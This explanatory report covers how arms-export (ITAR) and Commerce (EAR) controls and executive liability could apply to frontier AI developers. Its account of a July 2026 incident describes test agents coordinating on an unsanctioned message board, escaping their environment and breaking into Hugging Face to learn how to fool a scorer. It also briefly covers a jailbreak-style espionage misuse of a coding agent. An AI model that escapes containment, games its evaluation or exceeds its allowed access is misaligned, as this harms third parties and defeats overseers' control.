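# Arms-Export Controls and Executive Liability for Frontier AI Developers: How They Would Work and Whether They Would Be Effective

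## What do these proposals ask for, and what problems are they meant to solve?

Export controls and executive liability are two ways a government could regulate frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The few such companies include Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and SpaceXAI (Grok). Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, estimate that the United States and China together control about ninety per cent of the computing power that frontier systems depend on.

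An export control would treat a frontier model as a weapon or as "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military applications. The developer would need a government licence before providing the model to foreigners. Under executive liability, the people who run the company could be fined, banned from the industry or imprisoned for what it does. Both ideas have backers in Washington. Licensing controls who receives the technology, while personal penalties are meant to influence the decisions of the people in charge of it.

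### Weights, access and open release

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) explains that the weights matter to regulators because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model without further help from the developer. The developer cannot monitor how that copy is used or take it back.

Most American frontier developers keep their weights private. As Vagle explains in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026), they run the models on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests and receive answers over the internet without getting the weights. The developer can therefore filter requests, keep records and close accounts. Developers of open-weight models give up these controls because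 they publish the weights and users run the models themselves.

A control's reach depends on which of these things it covers. A licence rule for weights alone would hardly affect foreign customers of an API, because they never receive the weights. It would mostly affect the developer's own staff, because American law counts the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"). A rule on access would cover the foreign customers, but Rozenshtein doubts that using a model remotely is an export under the present regulations.

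A government could also try to control what a model produces. The Law Reform Institute, working with a specialist in arms-export classification, asked models from four leading US developers for information about several categories of military equipment. Every model produced material that would probably count as controlled technical data under the State Department's arms-export rules, according to Just Security. If that result is right, a model's answers may be sensitive regardless of who holds its weights.

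Open-weight releases are even harder to control through licensing, because the developer has no list of who downloads the weights. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and scheduled its weights for publication within the month. An American licence requirement does not stop a Chinese company from publishing its own model's weights.

### A licence for the technology, a penalty for the person

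The US government has already applied export licensing to AI models once. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unless it had a licence. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In October, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reported a senior Pentagon official's view that such controls could rein in the AI companies themselves, a broader aim than keeping technology out of foreign hands.

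Politicians often use "liability" for both the liability of companies and the liability of individuals. When a company is liable, a court orders it to pay. The money comes from its shareholders or insurers, and the manager who made the bad decision may keep both job and bonus. Personal liability penalizes that manager directly, and some penalties, above all prison, cannot be passed to anyone else. But personal liability is harder to prove. A claimant suing a company can often succeed by showing that its product was defective, while a prosecutor of an individual normally has to connect the harm to something that person did, knew of or neglected.

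Several bills before Congress concern only companies. The AI LEAD Act would let victims bring federal product-liability claims when an AI system causes harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

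Other proposals leave unclear whether companies or their executives would be liable. Representative Ro Khanna wants "liability or criminal sanction" for anyone who creates an AI that does illegal things, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI*, but his wording could mean a firm or its chief executive. Senators Chris Murphy and Josh Hawley announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill on hacking by AI agents, on 1 October. Murphy said it would make the heads of big AI companies "develop responsibly or face prison time", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, but the provisions described in that article apply to "developers" and "operators" of agents and do not name chief executives.

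Contracts can shift the cost of civil claims from one company to another, but they cannot transfer a criminal conviction. For example, one large AI provider's updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes, as the law firm Dickinson Wright points out in *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

Much of the 2026 debate stems from a test that went wrong in July, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, meaning systems that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the trouble, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part. OpenAI ran the models without some of the safeguards its public products have, to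 see what they could do at full strength. It intended the agents to work separately inside a sealed environment.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents found ways to communicate, reached the open internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share models and data. The agents ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data, although no human had directed them to do so.

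OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that roughly 1,200 agents had shared more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack, apparently to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Agents recognised in their logged reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but joined in anyway.

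Who should be held responsible depends more on what people at OpenAI knew than on what the agents did. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a run of the same cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The next day responders found signs that the agents had taken administrator-level control of that service, and they took the service offline. Cyber testing resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not yet know of the message board or understand its significance.

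Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected its data. A new alert on 19 July prompted the investigation that led OpenAI to its own agents. OpenAI linked them to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July and disclosed its role on 21 July.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Forlini noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents. The chronology also comes from OpenAI. The METR and Redwood researchers concentrated on 7 to 13 July, OpenAI's internal investigation was outside their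 remit, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their text. They provide independent evidence of how the agents behaved, but a case against an individual would depend on who saw the warnings and who let the tests restart, and the evidence on that comes mostly from OpenAI.

Woodward and Rogoyski object to the common claim that the models had "gone rogue", because it shifts attention from the people who disabled the safeguards and left the environment poorly sealed. They also say that the models did what they were instructed to do, which is hard to reconcile with agents noting that they had strayed outside their task. Their point about the people still holds, though, and a court could punish those people, not the models.

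### Five harms that regulation may aim at

The intrusion is one kind of harm among several, and a rule that suits one kind can miss the others entirely.

One problem is the theft of model weights. If an outsider or an employee copies the file, the developer cannot refuse requests made to that copy or shut it down. After July, OpenAI promised to control access to its own weights more tightly.

Hostile states may also use a model without stealing it. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked with high confidence to the Chinese state had tricked Anthropic's commercial coding agent into running an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations. The group presented the job as defensive security testing and delegated an estimated eighty to ninety per cent of the tactical work to the AI. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and humans had to check the model's work because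 it tended to invent results. Still, Woodward and Rogoyski treat the case as a turning point, because documented misuse before 2025 had mostly meant better phishing messages and faster malware.

Those older uses belong to a third harm, misuse by customers, from petty fraudsters to criminal gangs. Such misuse is getting cheaper. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company, though none finished it. A full attempt cost about £65. By July, Kimi K3 could get through a different simulated corporate network in one try out of ten. The strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven tries out of ten, but the testers had turned off their safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not have had the same help.

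A developer's own agents can cause harm without a malicious user. The Hugging Face incident is the best-documented example, though it may not be the earliest. In May 2026, an attack involving hundreds of packages forced the software registry RubyGems to pause new sign-ups. Independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI agents. According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI says it is investigating.

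The last of the five harms is a reckless decision made under competitive pressure, such as skipping a test or releasing a model too early because a rival might get there first. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". This is one former insider's judgement, and Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that some of the industry's talk of danger is salesmanship. They do see a reason for the race, though. A Google memo leaked in 2023 argued that no AI company had a "moat", a lasting advantage that rivals could not copy, and a company without one has to keep advancing to stay ahead. This harm is also the hardest to prove, because it requires showing why somebody made a choice. The July intrusion is another example if haste explains why OpenAI restarted its tests two days after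 taking the compromised service offline.

### What would count as effective

"Effective" can mean several things, and four questions separate them.

A licence requirement for foreign customers would not have applied to the model that caused most of the damage in July, because that model was an internal prototype with no customers.

Enforcing a rule requires a way to detect breaches and a company or person within reach of the courts. Senator Richard Blumenthal raised the problem of enforcement with the "morally binding" safety pledge that the White House prefers to legislation, saying that companies could simply stop being morally bound (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, 2026).

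The value of executive liability depends largely on whether it changes behaviour beforehand, since punishing an executive after an AI agent has shut down a hospital does little for the patients. Hawley argues that developers who expected to pay would take more care in training their models. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he accurately calls this a prediction. Deterrence is hard to measure in any field because a prevented disaster leaves few traces.

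The June order cut off businesses and government users in allied countries without warning or contractual remedy. A ban on foreign nationals also applies to the developers' own foreign staff. Rozenshtein expects it to shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worry the government, and according to another Lawfare article, it would shut out most of the American labs' engineers. House Speaker Mike Johnson objects that with hurried regulation of any kind, the United States would "lose the race to China".

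Liability could also make companies less candid. OpenAI voluntarily gave outside researchers about 1,300 transcripts of its agents' actions and reasoning. METR says that, while writing its report, it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in. An executive who faced prison over the contents of those transcripts would have a much stronger reason to keep them private, unless the law also required their disclosure.

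## How does ITAR work, and what would it mean for an AI developer to fall under it?

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are the State Department's rules for exporting military goods, information and services. They would apply to a frontier model if the US government decided to treat it as a weapon. For now, they do not affect most of an AI developer's business, because ITAR covers only what appears on a government list of military items, and that list has no entry for general-purpose AI models.

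### The statute and the list

ITAR's legal basis is section 38 of the Arms Export Control Act. That section lets the President control the export of "defense articles" and "defense services" and decide which items count as either. Those items make up the US Munitions List (USML). The President has delegated these powers to the State Department, where the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls maintains the list and issues licences.

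A defense article is any item on the list, including software. The list also covers technical data, which is the information needed to design, build, operate, repair or modify a defense article, so the drawings for a missile need a licence just as the missile does. A company provides a defense service when it helps a foreign person with any of those activities. The help can be purely verbal, and the National Law Review (2026) warns AI companies that a virtual meeting or whiteboard session may count.

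Any company in the business of making defense articles must register with the State Department and pay a fee, even if it never sells abroad. It then needs a licence for each export unless an exemption applies. Officials deciding on a licence must consider, among other things, whether the export would contribute to an arms race, help someone develop weapons of mass destruction or support terrorism. The department's policy is to refuse licences for exports to China, Iran, North Korea and several other countries. Close allies get easier treatment. Canada has a partial exemption, and in December 2023 Congress provided for an exemption for approved companies and people in Australia and the United Kingdom.

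ITAR also has a deemed-export rule, which treats showing technical data to a foreign person as an export to every country where that person holds or has ever held citizenship. A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, US national or lawful permanent resident (a green-card holder), so the rule covers researchers on work visas. If a Canadian engineer grew up as a Chinese citizen, the policy of denial for China applies to showing that engineer technical data.

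ITAR excludes information in the public domain, but according to Just Security, the information must have reached the public through particular channels, such as bookshops, public libraries or university research of the kind that scholars ordinarily publish. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the Commerce Department's rules for dual-use items, have a wider exclusion that covers publicly accessible websites. Some information on the internet may therefore be exempt from the EAR but still count as technical data under ITAR.

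Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules faces up to twenty years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. Civil penalties do not require wilfulness, so an honest mistake is no defence. The maximum civil penalty per violation, adjusted for inflation as of January 2025, is $1,271,078 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Settlements tend to be well below the maximum. In August 2024 the defence manufacturer RTX agreed to pay $200 million over 750 alleged violations, about $267,000 each, and the State Department let it spend half of that on improving its own compliance.

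A company that thinks the State Department was wrong to list its product has little recourse. Section 38 bars courts from reviewing the designation of an item as a defense article. The Code of Federal Regulations also excludes decisions under the Act from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. Constitutional claims are harder to block. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, accept that the First Amendment may give model algorithms or outputs some protection, though they discuss model licensing and the classification of research, not ITAR.

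### When ITAR already catches an AI model

Under ITAR, a model's intended purpose matters more than its capabilities. ITAR covers an AI system that is specially designed or modified for a listed weapon, or built into one. The National Law Review gives examples such as software that identifies targets, guides weapons or improves electronic-warfare countermeasures. The system's source code and weights may be technical data, and so may training data that reveals, for example, a listed weapon's performance limits.

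If a developer trained its general-purpose model further on radar data from a missile programme, the radar data and the modified weights would probably be technical data. The original model would not become technical data just because it was the starting point, and the developer could go on selling it.

The law firm Hinckley Allen (2023) told clients that the USML would cover the results of any AI research project the Defense Department funds for military purposes. That is probably too broad. Several USML entries cover equipment being developed with Defense Department money, but they make an exception where the contract identifies both civil and military uses. A frontier developer with a Pentagon contract would want its lawyers to check which uses the contract identifies.

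General-purpose models fall outside the USML mainly because export control lists cover items that meet specific technical specifications, as the Stockholm research institute SIPRI explains. A model that drafts emails, writes code and answers physics questions meets none of the USML's specifications. Some entries also cover anything "specially designed" for a listed item, which could in principle include a great deal of software. But the definition of that phrase excludes software that a company developed for general use, with no particular product in mind, as long as the company has documents from the time of development to prove it. The software remains excluded even if an army later buys it.

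A developer that is unsure whether ITAR or the EAR governs its product can ask the State Department to decide by filing a commodity jurisdiction request. This takes time, and the department may decide that ITAR applies. The developer can instead classify the product itself, but if it gets that wrong, it is liable for every unlicensed export it made.

### How the State Department could list a frontier model

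A model could be added to the USML even if it had civilian customers. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), which revised the list, restates that an item belongs on it if the item provides "a critical military or intelligence advantage" or, for weapons, has an inherently military function. The revision added large underwater drones that can operate without a human for more than a day or over more than 70 nautical miles. Oceanographers and oil companies use some of these drones, and several commenters objected. The department agreed that the drones had civil uses but kept them on the list because a buyer could easily turn one that size into a weapon. It did add a licence exemption for certain activities with them.

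Officials could make much the same argument about a frontier model. If it can find unknown software flaws and write working attacks, it arguably provides a critical intelligence advantage, even if many people also use it for ordinary tasks. Wording the entry would be harder. For the drones, the State Department could set a weight of 3,000 pounds, which it estimated was the smallest size that would allow significant weaponization. A model has no comparable property. A threshold based on the computing power used in training would be easy to check but would go out of date as training became more efficient. A threshold based on test scores would depend on who ran the test and how hard they tried to get the model to perform well.

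The procedure could be very quick. The State Department treats changes to the list as a military or foreign affairs function, which exempts it from the usual duty to publish a proposal and invite comments first. It used that exemption in 2025 to change the entry that covers birdshot. Two other routes are even faster. Under Category XXI, a single department official can add an article that fits nowhere else on the list until the department amends the proper category. The department can also modify an entry temporarily, and these changes can last for years. *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2026), which the department published in August, extended a temporary change to part of the military electronics category for another two years.

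Removing an item from the USML takes longer than adding one, because the President must first give two congressional committees thirty days' notice. Section 38 does not require this notice for additions. Listing a model would also end the Commerce Department's jurisdiction over it, since the EAR generally do not apply to anything on the USML. If the State Department listed a model in a hurry after an incident, the developer would have a new regulator, almost no access to the courts and a slow process for getting the model removed from the list.

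### Controlling what a model writes

A model that is not on the list can still produce information that is on it, because the definition of technical data depends on what the information describes, not on whether a person or a machine wrote it.

The Law Reform Institute's test of four US developers' models suggests that this already happens. Every model produced probable technical data in at least one category. A specialist who had previously analysed for the State Department whether products belonged on the USML helped to judge the answers. The testers asked straightforward questions without jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), so a determined adversary would probably have obtained more.

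The institute presents this as a proof of concept. Nobody built anything from the answers to see whether they were correct, and an expert's opinion that something is technical data is not a ruling by the State Department. The institute kept the categories secret to avoid publishing a guide for evading the rules. Its article in Just Security also omits the models' names and the number of questions, so other researchers cannot repeat the test or tell whether such answers were common or rare. The test dates from 2025 at the latest, and today's models are considerably stronger. It is decent evidence that an ordinary user can get controlled information from a public model, but it did not address whether a foreign weapons programme would learn anything useful from that information.

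A developer can control a model's weights by guarding a set of files and deciding who may open them. Controlling its answers is very different, because each answer is new and goes to a user whose nationality the developer often does not know. Classifying a single piece of information can take an expert hours, and the right decision also depends on the recipient. Just Security gives an example in which the same information might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, might need one for a South African in the United States, and might be off limits for a Russian in Russia. A developer could refuse every question that touches on a controlled technology, but ITAR and the EAR together cover so much of aerospace, advanced manufacturing and other fields that the product would become useless to many students and engineers.

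The public-domain exclusion solves part of the problem, because a lot of what models write repeats published material. But a model can also assemble scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published, and sending an answer to one user does not publish it. The rules on defense services also require approval for a service even if every fact involved is public, so an American engineer who coached a foreign missile team entirely from textbooks would still need permission. It is unclear whether a company provides a defense service when its chatbot does the coaching.

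It is also unclear who the exporter is. The institute argues that it should be the company that developed the model and gave the user access, at least when the weights are private. The company could still be liable if a user tricked the model, because the standard for civil violations is strict. If the institute is right about this and about its test results, leading AI companies may already have exported technical data without licences. When it published the article, neither the State Department nor the Commerce Department had issued authoritative guidance on the question.

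The same rules can apply to safety testing. To learn whether a model will help design a weapon, testers have to ask it to and read its answers. Lawfare points out that confidential test results generally do not qualify for the public-information exclusions, so an American tester may need authorisation before sharing a controlled answer with a foreign colleague.

The institute recommends that regulators concentrate on the most sensitive technologies instead of demanding perfection, expect less from developers on other technologies, and consider whether foreign models already provide the same information. This approach seems sensible, because no developer could obey a rule against every answer that contains controlled information.

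### What one developer would need

A hypothetical developer has 1,000 technical staff, 300 of whom are foreign persons. An overseas customer uses its model through an API, and the developer plans to publish the model's weights.

Today the developer needs nothing under ITAR for the model itself. If it accepted a contract to adapt the model for missile guidance, it would have to register, keep the project on separate systems and staff it with US persons or authorised foreigners. Everyone else at the company could work as before. Defence companies and universities manage such projects with a technology control plan, which typically includes staff screening, logs, restricted access and regular audits.

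Now suppose the State Department lists the model. The 700 US persons can keep working on it. The other 300 each need authorisation before they see the weights, unpublished training code or detailed design documents. Authorisation often takes a month or more, so almost a third of the developer's technical staff would be off its main product for at least several weeks. If 80 of the 300 are or were Chinese citizens, they would probably never get authorisation, and the developer would have to find them unrelated work or let them go. Any of them who got a green card would no longer need authorisation, but people born in China can wait many years for one.

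The State Department could soften this with an exemption. The Commerce Department did so in June 2026, when its second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Whether ITAR would cover an overseas customer's remote use of a model depends on how the department words the entry. The customer receives answers but never the weights, so on a narrow reading the developer sends no defense article abroad. But section 38 covers services as well as goods, and the department could try to classify remote use of a listed model as a defense service. ITAR might therefore be a firmer basis for controlling API access than the EAR. Rozenshtein doubts that remote use is an export at all under the EAR.

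If the department took that view, a customer in Germany would need to appear on a licence. A customer in Britain could use the exemption if approved by both the American and British governments. The department would almost certainly refuse a licence for a customer in China. The U.S. Code also requires a licence holder to report each export within fifteen days, including its quantity, value and end user. That rule suits physical shipments such as a crate of rifles, but the department would have to adapt it for a customer who sends thousands of requests an hour.

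The developer would almost certainly have to cancel the open-weight release. A licence application has to identify the recipients, which is impossible for a public download, and some of them would be in China. The developer could not argue that the weights enter the public domain once they are online, because publishing controlled data without permission may itself be a violation. The State Department took this position in 2013, when it told Defense Distributed, a group that had posted designs for a 3D-printed pistol, to take the files down while officials decided whether they were technical data. The group sued on free-speech grounds, and the litigation lasted years. If the AI developer had published its weights before the listing, a takedown order could not recover the copies people had already downloaded.

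### How ITAR reaches individuals

ITAR already makes particular people answerable for exports. Each company that applies for licences needs an "empowered official" to sign the applications. This official must be a US person who works for the company, has some authority over policy or management, and understands the export laws and the penalties for breaking them. The official has the right to investigate any proposed export and to refuse to sign without being penalised. A frontier developer under ITAR would therefore have at least one employee with legal backing to hold up a foreign deployment, although that employee need not be the chief executive. Anyone who wilfully misstates a material fact in an application faces up to twenty years in prison, the same maximum as for exporting illegally.

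The statute also counts an applicant's president, chief executive and other senior officers as parties to the export. If one of them has been convicted under any of a long list of laws, including those on espionage and foreign bribery, the company cannot get a licence unless the government makes an exception. A developer whose main product needed licences could lose much of its foreign business because of one executive's conviction.

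Prosecutors can also charge individuals, as they did in *United States v. Roth*. John Reece Roth was a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee who worked on an Air Force project to control the flight of drones with plasma devices. He gave two graduate students, one from China and one from Iran, access to technical data, and took project documents on a trip to China. A university export-control officer had warned him about the rules. In 2008 a jury convicted him of conspiracy, wire fraud and fifteen counts of exporting defense articles and services without a licence, and the judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

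Roth appealed, arguing that the government should have had to prove he knew the items were on the USML. In 2011 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit disagreed, holding that it was enough to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful.

The head of an AI company who let foreign researchers keep working on a listed model after the company's lawyers had said to stop would be in a similar position to Roth. An executive who knew nothing about it would be much safer, because the crime requires wilfulness. Roth shared the data himself, but chief executives usually act through other people, so prosecutors would need messages or testimony to connect them to the decision.

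The crime also covers only unlicensed exports and related offences such as false statements. Unless controlled material reached a foreign person, an executive would not commit it by recklessly releasing a dangerous model to American customers, or by ignoring warnings about an agent that later attacked an American company.

### Who has proposed it, and where the list is heading

No legislator or official appears to have publicly proposed applying ITAR to general-purpose AI models, although an obscure bill may do so. The AI LEAD Act, the CLAIM Act and the AI Agent Accountability Act deal with liability, and the June 2026 directive relied on the Commerce Department's powers. The Law Reform Institute has come closest, asking the State Department to work out how ITAR applies to what models write, but it has not called for the models themselves to be added to the U.S. Munitions List.

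The State Department is trying to shorten the USML. On 1 October 2026 it proposed amendments, with comments due by 30 November. The proposal follows an April 2025 executive order that called for a review focused on the most sensitive technologies, as Legal 500's *ITAR Reform In 2026* (2026) explains. It would remove most radar altimeters, some grenade launchers, some protective eyewear and many parts for submarines and underwater vehicles. These items would generally move to the Commerce Department's rules. The National Law Review's *Proposed Rule on Broad Revisions to ITAR and its U.S. Munitions List* (2026) describes the proposal as part of a renewed effort to reserve ITAR for technology that gives a critical military or intelligence advantage.

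None of the four categories losing items deals with AI, but the department's questions to industry bear on whether AI models should be listed. According to Mondaq (2026), officials want to know which listed items are in normal commercial use, which have actual or anticipated civil applications, and which are so widely available abroad that they no longer provide a critical advantage. A commercial frontier model plainly meets the first two descriptions, and it arguably meets the third, given Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3. Having asked these questions about altimeters, officials would have some trouble justifying the listing of a chatbot used by millions of civilians, though the case of underwater drones shows that they might list it anyway.

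The proposal would also clarify that a company may publish unclassified descriptions of what a listed product does and how well it performs without a licence, provided they do not reveal its specifications or explain how it works. The developer of a listed model could therefore probably publish the model's benchmark scores. It might need permission to share details of the model's training or safeguards, which outside safety researchers often need.

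An example in the proposal shows how much a product's original purpose matters. According to Legal 500's *DDTC Publishes ITAR Omnibus Amendments Proposed Rule* (2026), a helicopter designed to deliver munitions would stay on the list even if its owner removed the weapons and used it only to fight forest fires, because the airframe would still have features that exist only for delivering munitions. Developers of general-purpose models, by contrast, built their products for the public, and the military came to them later.

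## How do the Commerce Department's dual-use controls reach AI?

General-purpose AI models are not on the US Munitions List, so their export comes under the EAR, the Commerce Department's rules for dual-use items. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). They are usually less burdensome than ITAR, because exporters do not have to register and most products can go to most countries without a licence. But BIS has several ways to restrict an AI model, some of which apply even if the model is not on any list.

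### Listed and unlisted products

The Commerce Control List gives each entry a five-character code. BIS created the code 4E091 for model weights in 2025. The 4 stands for computers, the E for technology (software would be D), and the last three digits identify the particular control. An exporter can work out from the entry which countries it needs a licence for.

Products that are subject to the EAR but have no entry of their own fall into a residual category called EAR99 and seldom need a licence. A general-purpose model probably belongs there today, unless its encryption or another feature puts it under a specific entry.

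An EAR99 product can still need a licence because of how it will be used or who is buying it. An exporter needs a licence if it knows, for example, that the buyer will use the product to develop biological weapons, and "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that the buyer will do so. BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations it considers a risk, and for many of them the licence requirement covers everything subject to the EAR. A developer could therefore break the law by sending EAR99 model weights to a Chinese laboratory on that list without a licence.

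BIS can also tell a single company by letter that a certain kind of transaction now needs a licence, without publishing a rule. The department sent Anthropic one of these "is-informed" letters in June 2026.

ECRA lets the government restrict some activities of US persons as well as exports. US persons may not knowingly support certain weapons programmes or foreign military-intelligence agencies without a licence, even if they provide only a service. An AI company that knowingly sold API access to Chinese military intelligence would probably already need a licence.

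### How the EAR differ from ITAR

Both sets of rules cover deemed exports, but ITAR counts every citizenship a person has ever held, while the EAR count only the most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The EAR therefore treat a Canadian engineer who grew up as a Chinese citizen as Canadian, and usually require no licence.

The difference would matter to the hypothetical developer with 300 foreign staff, 80 of whom are or were Chinese citizens. Suppose 20 of those 80 have since become Canadian or British citizens. If BIS controlled the developer's weights only for China and other countries under a US arms embargo, the developer would need licences for the other 60, assuming none of its remaining 220 foreign staff came from another embargoed country. Under ITAR it would need authorisation for all 300.

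The EAR's deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not compiled software. BIS put model weights in group E, the technology group, so the rule can apply to them.

| | ITAR | EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | State Department | Commerce Department (BIS) |
| What triggers a licence | An item on the Munitions List, or a defense service | A combination of item, destination, recipient and use |
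| Foreign staff in the US | Every citizenship ever held counts | Only the latest citizenship or permanent residency counts |
| Published material | Exempt if it reached the public through particular channels | Exempt once anyone can get it freely, including from a website |
| Maximum criminal penalty per violation | 20 years in prison and $1 million | 20 years in prison and $1 million |
| Maximum civil penalty per violation (January 2025) | $1,271,078 or twice the transaction's value | $374,474 or twice the transaction's value |
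| Court review | No review of listing decisions; constitutional claims remain possible | ECRA rules out ordinary review of agency action; constitutional claims remain possible |

The EAR are lighter than ITAR mainly because fewer transactions need a licence. Wilful violations carry the same prison terms under both, and a company has little more chance of getting a court to overturn a control under the EAR than under ITAR.

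For AI, the two regimes differ most in how they treat published material. Under the EAR, a developer can generally take its weights outside the rules by posting them for anyone to download, without first getting permission. The State Department took the opposite position on the 3D-printed pistol files. A developer of open-weight models would therefore much prefer to be regulated by BIS.

### Adding a new technology to the list

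ECRA's section on "emerging and foundational" technologies, 50 U.S.C. 4817, requires the government to keep looking for technologies that are essential to national security but not yet controlled. Officials must consider whether other countries are developing the technology, how a control would affect American research and whether the control would slow the technology's spread. They must also give the public a chance to comment. Once they identify a technology, BIS must control it and at least require a licence to export it to countries under a US embargo, including China, which is under an arms embargo.

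BIS began using this power in November 2018, when it asked for comments on fourteen broad fields, including AI. Its examples of AI included neural networks and language processing. The process did not produce a general AI entry. Neural networks were already used in products such as phone cameras and spam filters, so it is hard to see how an entry for them could have worked.

A faster option is the temporary category 0Y521, where Y stands for the item's product group. If the Defense and State Departments agree, BIS can put an item there for a year, and extend the period, while it looks for a permanent solution. Exporters then need a licence to send the item to any country except Canada.

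BIS used this category for AI software in January 2020. The entry covered programs specially designed to train neural networks to analyse satellite imagery and similar data automatically, but only if they had a particular set of features, such as an interface for marking objects in the images. BIS could define the software by its features because it did only one job. For a frontier model, BIS would need another measure, as the State Department would for the Munitions List.

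### The only rule that listed model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used training compute to define which model weights to control. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created entry 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations.

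A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the threshold. Llama would have been exempt anyway, because the rule did not apply to open-weight models. BIS also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since a buyer could download a better one.

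The rule required a licence to send the weights it covered to any country. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that weights were even riskier to export than chips, because a thief could copy them and send them anywhere instantly. The bureau would judge applications by the destination, the model's performance and the recipient's security measures. Companies based in the United States and eighteen allied destinations, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could transfer weights among those places without a licence if they met certain conditions.

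BIS deliberately left API access unrestricted. It wanted to control where the weights were stored while letting foreign customers keep using the models. If the rule had taken effect, an American developer might have needed a licence to store its weights in a Brazilian data centre, but it could still have served Brazilian customers from Virginia.

The AI Diffusion Rule never took effect in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that BIS would not enforce the rule. Many people have treated that announcement as the rescission. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* makes this mistake in its title, although the article explains that BIS had only announced a plan to rescind the rule.

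GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that Commerce had published two versions of the announcement. It had "announced" a rescission in one and "initiated" a rescission in the other. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. In May 2026 GAO concluded that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The weights entry was therefore still law, though unenforced, when Commerce restricted Anthropic's models by letter a month later.

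The formal rescission came on 19 November 2026, as part of a new rule on chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and the National Law Review (2026) both report that the rule removes entry 4E091. The National Law Review adds that it also removes a companion provision that extended the weights control to some models made abroad. BIS kept the provision that lets it control advanced chips made anywhere with American technology.

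The control on weights was on the books for twenty-two months. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the new rule includes the statement that its predecessor "has never been enforced". Nobody ever had to apply for a licence, so neither supporters nor opponents of weight controls can cite the control as evidence.

### Why remote use is a gap

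The EAR cover exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. In each case, an item reaches a recipient. A customer who uses a computer over the internet receives results, but the computer and its software stay where they are.

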